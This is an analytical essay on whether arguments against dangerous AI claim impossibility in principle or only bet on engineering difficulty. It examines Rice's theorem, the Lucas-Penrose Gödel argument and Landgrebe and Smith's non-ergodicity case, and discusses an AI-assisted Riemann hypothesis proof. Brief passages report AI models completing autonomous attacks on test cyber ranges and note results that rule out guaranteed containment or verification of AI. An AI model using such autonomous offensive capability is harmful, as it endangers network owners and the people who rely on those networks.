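# Arguments that dangerous AI cannot be built: which claim impossibility and which bet on difficulty

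## What it means to say that an AI capability is impossible

Impossibility arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) are arguments that AI systems will never gain some ability, or will not gain it for a long time. Debates about risk concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking into networks autonomously or doing AI research very fast. A system could have one of these without being an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Some sceptics think that logic, mathematics or physics rules out dangerous AI, while others think that the engineering will prove too hard, too slow or too expensive. Both groups tend to use the word "impossible", often without making clear which of these they mean.

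Take the sentence "AI will never run a large cyberattack unaided." A speaker could mean at least five things by it.

| What the speaker means | A reason the speaker might offer | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| It would contradict a theorem | The attacker would have to solve a problem that no program can solve | In-principle argument |
| It would contradict a law of nature | The attack would need signals that travel faster than light | In-principle argument |
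| One kind of system cannot do it | A chatbot that gives one answer and stops cannot carry out an attack of many steps | Design-bound limit |
| The resources are out of reach | Nobody can gather enough chips, electricity or money | Engineering bet |
| It will not happen by a given date | Progress is too slow for it to happen before 2035 | Engineering bet |

An in-principle argument is an argument that logic, mathematics or a law of nature rules out a capability, however much effort people put into building it. A design-bound limit applies to one kind of system but not to machines in general. An engineering bet is a forecast that a capability is possible but nobody will achieve it, either ever or by some date, because it is too hard, slow or expensive.

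Only some of the five readings imply others. If a theorem rules out an attack, the attack is impossible at any budget and by any date. But a limit on chatbots that answer once doesn't show that the attack will be impossible in 2035, because somebody may have built a different kind of system by then. The readings can also be wrong in different ways. A single successful attack would show that the theorem never applied, whereas a forecast about 2035 can come true even if the reasoning behind it was poor.

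### Some computing terms

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave an exact definition of solving a problem by a mechanical method. Turing's version, the Turing machine, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same solvable problems, and later definitions turned out to be equivalent too, as Campero, Shiller and colleagues recount in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves it. The equivalence concerns only which answers a machine can reach, not how it reaches them or how long it takes.

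Some problems are not computable. The best known is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Other problems are computable but intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve them grow too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. A proof of intractability establishes how fast the required resources grow, but not whether that growth is prohibitive for the sizes and cases that come up in practice. An argument that AI will fail because a problem is intractable therefore usually relies partly on a bet about those sizes and cases.

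Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines them and passes the result on. A training algorithm sets these weights, rather than a person setting them by hand. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The network's abilities therefore depend on the examples, and its performance may drop under distribution shift, when it is used in situations that differ from those it trained on.

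A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Each prediction takes one pass through the network. Developers can also build an agent by running the model in a loop, giving it tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeding the results of each action back to it. A theorem about what a network can do in one pass may not hold for an agent.

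### The parts of an impossibility result

A theorem about Turing machines is a mathematical result, so an argument that uses one to show what AI will do must also connect the mathematics to the world. Physicists have had a similar problem with no-go theorems, which seem to prove that nature or theory does not allow some goal. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, breaks such results into five elements.

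There is a goal G, the thing whose possibility is in question. There are physical assumptions P about the systems involved, and a mathematical structure M that represents them. The derivation takes place within a framework F, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model. Finally there are background assumptions B, physical claims (usually well supported) that play no part in the derivation but that its outcome has to fit. A no-go result exists when something that follows from P, M and F contradicts either G or B. Dardashti writes the ways out as

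¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M

or in words: give up the goal, a physical assumption, a background assumption, the framework or the mathematical structure. The formula is a sketch of the routes open to researchers, and Dardashti warns against treating it as strict logic.

An impossibility proof shows only that the five elements cannot all hold together. People usually give up the goal, because it is the only element that nobody has established yet, but a valid theorem may count against one of the assumptions instead. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. The computer scientist Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that two marks on the ruler are enough to make it possible. Wantzel's theorem is still true, but using a marked ruler means giving up, in Dardashti's terms, the assumption about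 the tools. In physics, researchers thought for some years that theorems by John von Neumann and by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula ruled out their goals, but others later found ways around both.

Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is at first a guide to where to look next and an unreliable reason to stop looking. But if people try the alternatives and each one fails or leads to absurd results, the case against the goal gets stronger. The halting problem is in roughly this position, because rival definitions of computation kept turning out to be equivalent to Turing's.

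Two things change when one carries this scheme over from physics to AI. First, many of the assumptions describe a design, which an engineer can change, rather than nature, which nobody can. Second, the background assumptions now include the existence of human beings. People already run large cyberattacks, so a theorem that forbade any physical system from doing so would be contradicted by fact. Anyone who argues that AI cannot do it in principle therefore has to name something that people have and machines cannot have. Such a difference is hard for a theorem to establish, and the argument usually depends on a linking premise, which is an assumption, usually unproved, that connects the theorem to real AI systems.

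### Four questions for any such argument

The scheme suggests four questions to ask about an argument. What exactly does it rule out? Which linking premise does it depend on? Could a builder change whatever makes that premise true? Does it rule out what people fear?

A sceptic might defend the sentence about cyberattacks with Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to program behaviour in general. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has it. Containing an exploitable flaw seems to be such a property. The sceptic concludes that no AI can find the flaws in software, and therefore that no AI can carry out a cyberattack, since an attack needs a flaw to exploit.

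The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only a single program that returns a correct yes or no for every possible program. An attacker needs just one flaw in one target, so the linking premise, that an attacker needs such a program, is false. A builder can also let the tool answer "don't know", or aim it only at the sort of software that people write. Lipton's example, from the defenders' side, is Byron Cook's TERMINATOR project at Microsoft, which had good success in determining whether programs could hang the operating system, even though the general problem is undecidable.

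Rice's theorem comes closer to supporting fears of dangerous AI than to removing them, because it also means that no defender can build a checker that correctly judges every program. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected several dozen impossibility results that bear on AI, and a good share of them concern limits on predicting, explaining, verifying or containing AI systems. They conclude that the results about deduction, including Rice's, rule out a 100% guarantee of security. These results limit the people trying to keep AI safe without limiting the AI's capabilities.

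Linking premises are often harder to spot than in the Rice example. The "no free lunch" theorems, also on Brcic and Yampolskiy's list, show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible learning problem. Using them to argue against machine learning requires assuming that real problems resemble that even average, but real problems have structure, which lets some algorithms beat others. Lipton recalls a paper from the early 1900s (he had lost the reference) that used correct physical laws and reasonable energy figures to prove that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The proof assumed that the rocket's mass stays constant, but a rocket gets lighter as it burns its fuel.

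Asking exactly what an argument rules out can also expose vagueness in the original sentence. "AI will never run a large cyberattack unaided" could mean three different things. It could mean that no AI can get through an elaborate test network alone. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. SecurityWeek reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the hardest of these ranges, so a sceptic who meant this is already wrong. The sentence could also mean that no AI can attack a live network with people defending it. A sceptic who meant that can point out that, as AISI notes, its ranges lack active defenders and carry no penalty for setting off alerts. Finally, it could mean that no AI can do what OpenAI lists as one way to reach its "Critical" threshold,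 which is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

On the last question, Dardashti points out that proving a goal G impossible does not prove a lesser goal G′ impossible, even if achieving G would also mean achieving G′. For example, an AI system that matched people at everything could hack, but a proof that no system can match people at everything would not show that no system can hack.

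### A precedent from the debate on machine consciousness

Campero and colleagues sort objections to digital consciousness, the idea that digital systems could have experiences, into three degrees of force. A degree 1 objection is to computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system organises its computations, but it does not directly rule out a conscious digital machine. A degree 2 objection is that serious practical obstacles make digital consciousness improbable, though not impossible. A degree 3 objection is that it is strictly impossible. This way of sorting is also useful for arguments about AI capability, although we can learn little about what digital systems could do from where Campero and colleagues place particular objections.

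Campero and colleagues apply the scheme to 14 examples and find that one line of thought can often be read in several ways. One of their illustrations touches on capability. Various AI researchers have argued that current algorithms lack something crucial for general intelligence. Campero and colleagues count this as a degree 2 objection to digital consciousness if one infers that every digital approach will have similar trouble. But if one infers that a different kind of program would succeed, the argument is not an objection to digital consciousness and may even support it.

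Degree 3 roughly matches an in-principle argument, and degree 2 roughly matches an engineering bet. Degree 3, however, covers only digital machines. Some philosophers hold that consciousness needs analog processing, which works with continuously varying physical quantities. Campero and colleagues note that even if this were right, it would not exclude AI on neuromorphic hardware, chips modelled on the brain. Degree 3 is therefore a design-bound limit, though on a very broad class of designs. Degree 1 also has a counterpart in the capability debate. If someone showed that the brain is not a computer, that would remove one reason for expecting powerful AI, but it would not show that AI will be weak, because a machine does not have to work like a brain to break into a network.

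### Possible in principle

Even if an argument that a capability is impossible fails, it doesn't follow that the capability is coming. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point in a 2005 reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker's article *So How Does the Mind Work?*: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues quote this line in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to criticize AI researchers who they think have slid from the idea that one could explain thinking as computation to the idea that engineers can build a thinking machine soon.

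It is fair to warn that something possible in principle may still be impractical. No law of physics forbids a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, but nobody is close to building one. Refuting an argument that an AI capability is impossible in principle therefore doesn't settle whether it is too difficult to build. That has to be judged on other evidence, such as costs, trends and the record of earlier forecasts. The warning matters less once a system has shown some of the ability in question. After a model has broken into a test network by itself, for example, the remaining question is how much harder it is to break into defended networks.

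Fodor did not always keep the two kinds of claim separate either. In a 2000 book, he argued that the mind as a whole cannot work by classical computation. How much a belief complicates a plan depends on the plan. For example, the belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Classical computation, on Fodor's account, responds only to features of a mental symbol that stay the same in every context. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, classify this as an in-principle argument because it purports to establish, without further experiments, what researchers cannot do. They also think the argument defeats itself, because definitions that Fodor had accepted make one of its premises false. Yet they observe that Fodor sometimes presents the argument as merely pointing out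 a pattern of failure in attempts to explain the mind computationally. The argument's premises do not include such a pattern. A pattern of failure would be a reason to bet against the computational approach, but each success would weaken that reason.

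## Gödel's theorem and the claim that machines cannot match mathematicians

The best-known attempt to derive a limit on machines from logic starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, argued that human mathematicians can do something that, because of this theorem, no computer can do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. AGI would then be impossible, at least on a computer.

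### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from them, all exact enough for a program to check any derivation. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, there is a sentence about whole numbers that PA can neither prove nor disprove. The same holds for every consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Adding such a sentence as an axiom settles that sentence, but the enlarged system has another that it can neither prove nor disprove.

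To find such a sentence, Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every derivation a code number. Whether the number x codes a proof of the sentence with code number y is then a matter of calculation, which one can express in PA. Now consider formulas that have a blank where a number can go, and let A(n) be this one:

*No number codes a proof of the sentence you get by writing n in the blank of formula number n.*

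A is itself a formula with a blank, so it has a code number, say k. Write k in the blank. The result, A(k), means that no number codes a proof of the sentence you get by writing k in the blank of formula number k. But that sentence is A(k) itself. Logicians call it G, the Gödel sentence of PA, and it amounts to "G has no proof in PA":

G ↔ ¬∃x Proof(x, ⌜G⌝)

where ⌜G⌝ is the code number of G.

Suppose that PA did prove G. Some number would code the proof, and a calculation in PA would confirm it. PA would then also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, and so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, therefore, G has no proof, and since that is what G means, G is true. (Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption to show that PA doesn't prove the negation of G either. J. B. Rosser later got by with consistency alone, using a different sentence.)

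### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas (1961) wrote in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that "Goedel's theorem seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false." He used "mechanism" to mean the view that we can explain minds as machines. His argument has four steps.

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the arithmetical sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
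3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So whatever machine somebody proposes as a model of the mind, there is something the mind can do and the machine cannot.

Lucas claims only to have an answer to each machine that a mechanist puts forward, so he doesn't need one sentence that defeats every machine. Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he had been writing in the wake of Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and meant to show that minds are not Turing machines.

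Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, where he asked what method mathematicians use to judge whether something is true. If the method were an algorithm and they knew which one, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true, which the algorithm could not do. The algorithm would therefore have to be too obscure for anyone to recognise as valid. Penrose thought this absurd, because mathematicians insist on breaking arguments into simple, obvious steps. But a proof can consist of simple steps even if the process that finds it, or that makes a step look obvious, is too complicated for anyone to understand.

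Penrose's 1994 book, *Shadows of the Mind*, contains two arguments. Most readers had ignored the second, but Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it the more interesting. It goes roughly as follows. Suppose a mathematician learns that a machine F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts her methods to yield only truths, so she concludes that F yields only truths. Let F′ be everything that follows from her methods together with the supposition "I am F". By the same reasoning, F′ yields only truths, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she has derived that sentence from her methods and the supposition, so it belongs to F′, which is impossible. Penrose concludes that she is not F, whatever F is.

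Chalmers argues that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's trust in her own methods and would arise without the machine. The sentence "My methods will never establish this sentence" shows how. If she is certain that her methods yield only truths, she can reason that they cannot establish the sentence, since it would then be false. But that reasoning establishes that the sentence is true, which contradicts what it says. Any reasoner who can think about her own reasoning in this way, machine or not, reaches a contradiction if she is certain that it is sound.

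Penrose also argued that if mathematical insight is not computable and the brain produces it, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He looked for this process in the unfinished theory of how quantum mechanics and gravity fit together. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it takes place in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland criticized both the logic and the biology, and Penrose and Hameroff replied that the criticism was misleading and in some respects factually wrong. Penrose's main reason for thinking that the brain needs such a process is the argument from Gödel, so on the question of what machines can do, the physics depends on the logic.

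### Can people do what the argument says they can?

The weak point is Lucas's third step. What Gödel's reasoning establishes is a conditional: *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove that too. In PA one can derive

Con(PA) → G

where Con(PA) is the sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. To get from there to G itself, a person or a machine has to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

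Lucas could answer that people do know that PA is consistent. Most mathematicians are sure of it, and they can prove it in set theory, a stronger system. But a computer working in set theory can prove it too. To beat every machine, a person would have to know that the system matching all of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. If such a system exists, it describes the workings of a brain, and nobody has written it down, let alone shown it to be consistent. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that we could be machines without contradicting the theorem, as long as we can't find out which machines we are.

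People also seem to have blind spots much like a machine's. C. H. Whiteley offered Lucas the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. It would be strange to conclude that everyone else has a mental power that Lucas lacks.

Human reasoning may not be consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from one of its axioms. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors and will usually admit them once a colleague points them out, so what matters is the conclusions they would stand by after careful reflection. This is a reasonable way to set aside slips, but the argument also requires mathematicians to know that their corrected reasoning contains no further contradiction. Frege's error was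 correctable too, and he didn't know about it until Russell wrote to him. Correcting errors also doesn't set people apart from machines, since a program can withdraw a result when it finds a mistake.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel claimed less than Lucas and Penrose did. He argued that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that the human mind can never prove. By "the human mind" he meant an idealised one, with no limits of time, memory or attention. Suppose some machine produces exactly the sentences that such a mind can prove. The mind proves only truths, so the machine is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can't produce that sentence, so the mind can't prove it either.

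Gödel was convinced that the first alternative was right, but he didn't think he could prove it. He expected a proof to become possible once somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. He called only the either-or statement a "mathematically established fact".

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, tested these claims by writing explicit axioms for the three concepts central to the debate: provability in a given system, provability by the idealised mind, and truth. Gödel's either-or is provable in the resulting framework, EAT, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the first alternative is not. EAT seems to contain every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose used, so Koellner concludes that their arguments fail and that no cleverer argument from the same assumptions will succeed.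 (Penrose's second argument of 1994 relies more heavily on truth, and Koellner treats it in a successor paper.) This result doesn't show that the mind is a machine. Someone could still defend Lucas's conclusion, but only by stating and justifying a new assumption.

Koellner also stresses that the question is narrow, because it concerns only the mathematical output of an idealised mind and leaves out creativity, judgement and everything that actual people do with limited time. So even a proof of the first alternative would not show that any living mathematician can outdo a computer.

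### What a system can prove about itself

A recent logic preprint bears on the idea that people can vouch for their own consistency and machines cannot. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it does not prove the formula Con(PA). Textbooks often state this more loosely, saying that no system can prove its own consistency. The preprint, *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), argues that the loose version is false.

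He starts from the claim that Con(PA) is stronger than the statement David Hilbert had in mind when he asked for consistency proofs. Hilbert's statement was about actual derivations, and it was that any given numeral (0, 1, 2 and so on) does not code a proof of a contradiction. Con(PA) begins with "for all x", and PA's axioms are too weak to restrict x to the ordinary numbers. The axioms also hold in "non-standard" structures with extra, infinitely large elements. In some of these structures, an extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no real proof corresponds to it.

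Artemov therefore replaces the single sentence with an infinite series of sentences of the form "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1," one for each numeral n. To prove the series, he uses a computable procedure s that, given n, constructs a PA proof of the nth sentence, together with a single PA proof that s works for every n. He calls this pair a selector proof and points out that mathematicians use such proofs all the time, for instance to show that every instance of a general scheme has a proof.

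Artemov accepts Gödel's mathematics, and PA still cannot prove Con(PA). Logicians may dispute whether a selector proof counts as a consistency proof. Getting from "for every n, PA proves that n codes no contradiction" to "no n codes a contradiction" requires trusting what PA proves, and PA's trustworthiness was what was in doubt. Artemov answers that the conviction comes from an ordinary mathematical argument, and that the formal version only certifies that this argument uses nothing beyond PA.

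He also writes that the result dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument and removes a supposed barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The first claim seems too strong, even if one accepts his notion of proof. The sentence G is still true and still has no proof in PA, so Lucas's second step still holds. The result does weaken the third step a little, because it gives machines a way to verify themselves that people had thought impossible. But Putnam and Benacerraf had already raised objections to that step, and those objections don't depend on the new preprint.

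### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

While philosophers argued about idealised minds, AI systems began to do mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis says that the real number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this assumption by no more than about √n. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

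*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes guiding Claude early on but writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's method for an analogous problem about function fields, which uses the fact that a root of an equation can count several times over. Whole numbers offer no obvious counterpart to this, so the argument instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, which transfer highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a count of primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

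They released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. It came to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. The formal statement, already in Lean's shared mathematics library, Mathlib, correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly the formal statement. Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check on university servers, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working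 with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, that also passed the checks.

Two of the checkers have a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that they will never accept an invalid derivation. Mathematicians justify their confidence in PA in the same way, by relying on a stronger system. In practice, both people and machines use a system without first proving its reliability within that system.

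Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge at first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove, and readers have to turn to the Lean code for those.

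In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede take this as a reason to doubt that mathematicians have gained much. They hold that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. A traditional proof lets mathematicians go through the reasoning themselves instead of taking somebody's word for it, and its ideas feed into later work, but seventeen million lines of code do neither.

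This describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, and many of them share the disappointment, but "empty" goes too far. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of existing theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of their conclusions are now established. The objection also concerns what people gain from the proof, not what the system that helped find it can do, and experts' current difficulty in following a proof isn't evidence that the system is weak at proving theorems.

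### What is left of the argument

The Riemann proof doesn't refute Lucas's argument, which is about the Gödel sentence of whatever system a machine embodies. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be an ordinary theorem that follows from Lean's standard axioms. A very simple program could in theory have found the proof by listing every derivation from those axioms, shortest first, though it would have taken absurdly long. Lucas's argument therefore never gave any reason to think that a machine couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, or anything else that mathematicians prove from axioms they have written down. Whether a machine could do so in a reasonable time was always an engineering question.

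Penrose's position is more vulnerable, because he held that working mathematicians rely on non-computable insight. A defender could say that Alpöge supplied that insight. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that the work took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. That may be right, but Claude runs on ordinary computers, and by Alpöge's account some of the most surprising ideas were Claude's. Other results needed far less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* report that the new results in OpenAI's large October release came mostly from single prompts. Even if human insight has a non-computable ingredient, much original mathematics evidently does not require it.

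The argument is even less relevant to dangerous capabilities. An attacker needs an exploitable flaw to break into a network, and an AI system needs a better training method to improve other AI systems. Neither task requires a system to assert its own Gödel sentence. Skill in mathematics may not carry over to messier work, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect that. Even if Penrose were right about the physics of the brain, the limit would apply only to Turing machines, since engineers could try to build devices that use the same physics.

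Lucas and Penrose do argue that it is impossible in principle for machines to match mathematicians. Their argument depends on the premise that people can know that whatever system describes their own reasoning is consistent. Nobody has established this premise, and Koellner's analysis indicates that its defenders' assumptions are not enough to establish it. Even if the premise were true, the argument would rule out only a computer that equals an idealised mathematician in every respect. A computer could still be better than any actual person at mathematics, hacking or AI research.

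## The claim that complex systems such as minds cannot be modelled

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue against AGI on the grounds that brains are too complex for anyone to capture in the kind of mathematical model a computer would need. They accept that minds are physical and obey the ordinary laws of physics. Their argument does not need Penrose's assumption that the brain uses a physical process no computer can simulate. The second edition (2025) keeps this core argument, and in October 2026 they published a short defence of it, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

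They define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with problems in the human world about as well as people do. Their argument, drawn from both the book and the paper, is as follows.

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate that system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
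4. Complex systems are non-ergodic (a term explained below), so nobody can obtain an adequate model of one.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple engineered devices, whose behaviour people can predict from equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they ascribe to complex systems. A complex system's parts change over time, they interact in ways that depend on their kind, and all four fundamental forces are at work. The system is non-ergodic, runs on a steady supply of energy, has no fixed boundary with its surroundings, and is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

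They allow that partial models exist. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares what a computer can do for the mind with what a forecast does for the weather. The book counts a model as adequate if its errors make no difference to the purpose it was built for, a definition Simon quotes in a longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024).

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

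A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at one moment. Dice are an example. Whether you roll one die 6,000 times or 6,000 dice once, the average is about 3.5. For a quantity X that varies with time t, the condition is

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time along a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic with respect to X if the average over time never converges, or if it converges to something other than E[X] in more than a negligible share of histories.

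Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets as many heads as tails has her wealth multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. Here is what happens to a stake of $100:

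| Rounds | Average over all players | Player with equal heads and tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to come out ahead, and only about one in seven gets that many. A few extremely lucky players pull up the average across all players, so a player who used it to predict her own result would be badly wrong.

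One can still model this gamble perfectly well. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, analyse the same bet and show that although wealth is not ergodic, the growth rate of its logarithm is. Its expected value per round is

½ (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) ≈ −0.053

which is the 5% loss that a typical player suffers over time. So the fact that a process is non-ergodic in one quantity may only mean that somebody has averaged the wrong thing.

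Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and write that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But on that account, a system is hard to model because it lacks patterns, so they would have to show that intelligent behaviour lacks them. Language, at least, has plenty, and they accept that language models are computable models of mostly correct syntax.

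### From the gamble to machine learning

Training a network f means making its average error on n examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far off the network is. What developers care about is the error to expect on cases the network will meet later:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) coming from a distribution D

According to statistical learning theory, a low R̂ makes a low R very likely if the training examples and the later cases come from the same D and there are enough examples for the kind of network in question. This guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift, when the later cases come from a different distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the world will always contain situations that the training data lacked. If they are right, no sample of human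 behaviour could be good enough.

This argument conflates non-ergodicity with distribution shift. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic but the coin never changes, so a program could learn how the game works from a few thousand tosses. Conversely, a cycle of seasons that repeats exactly every year is ergodic, yet a program trained only on summer days will face a distribution shift in winter. Showing that a process is non-ergodic therefore doesn't show that a trained system will face conditions its training didn't cover. Still, people change their habits and invent new things, so distribution shift is a real problem whether or not it has much to do with ergodicity.

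The more serious problem is that the theory only gives a condition under which a network will probably do well. It doesn't show whether a network will succeed or fail when that condition doesn't hold. A network trained to add small numbers may fail on large ones if it has memorised answers, or succeed if it has learned the rule. Finding out which happens, and how often, requires testing.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They also describe themselves as strict materialists, so on their view at least one kind of physical system can cope with novelty without being given a model of what is coming. They would answer that the brain can do this because it is a complex system and a computer is not. That difference may be real, but they don't show that it is responsible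 for the ability.

Simon doubts that people cope as well as the argument requires. People don't know whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Humans don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people. If it means muddling through with rules of thumb, a computer can use them too.

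### Emulating a brain and doing what it does

I expect most AI researchers to reject the second premise, that engineers can reach AGI only by emulating the human brain.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes simulation, in which a machine gets the same results as a person by any method, from emulation, in which it gets them in the same way as a person. AGI requires only simulation. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Their book discusses and rejects other routes to AGI, but ruling out the routes proposed so far doesn't show that there are no others.

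Even someone who wants to imitate brains may not need to copy one. Simon points out that nobody can predict exactly when and where a hurricane far out at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, a model might fail to predict what a particular person will do and still have human-level intelligence. His longer paper adds an analogy with the drum machines of the 1980s, which people still made music with even though they couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing.

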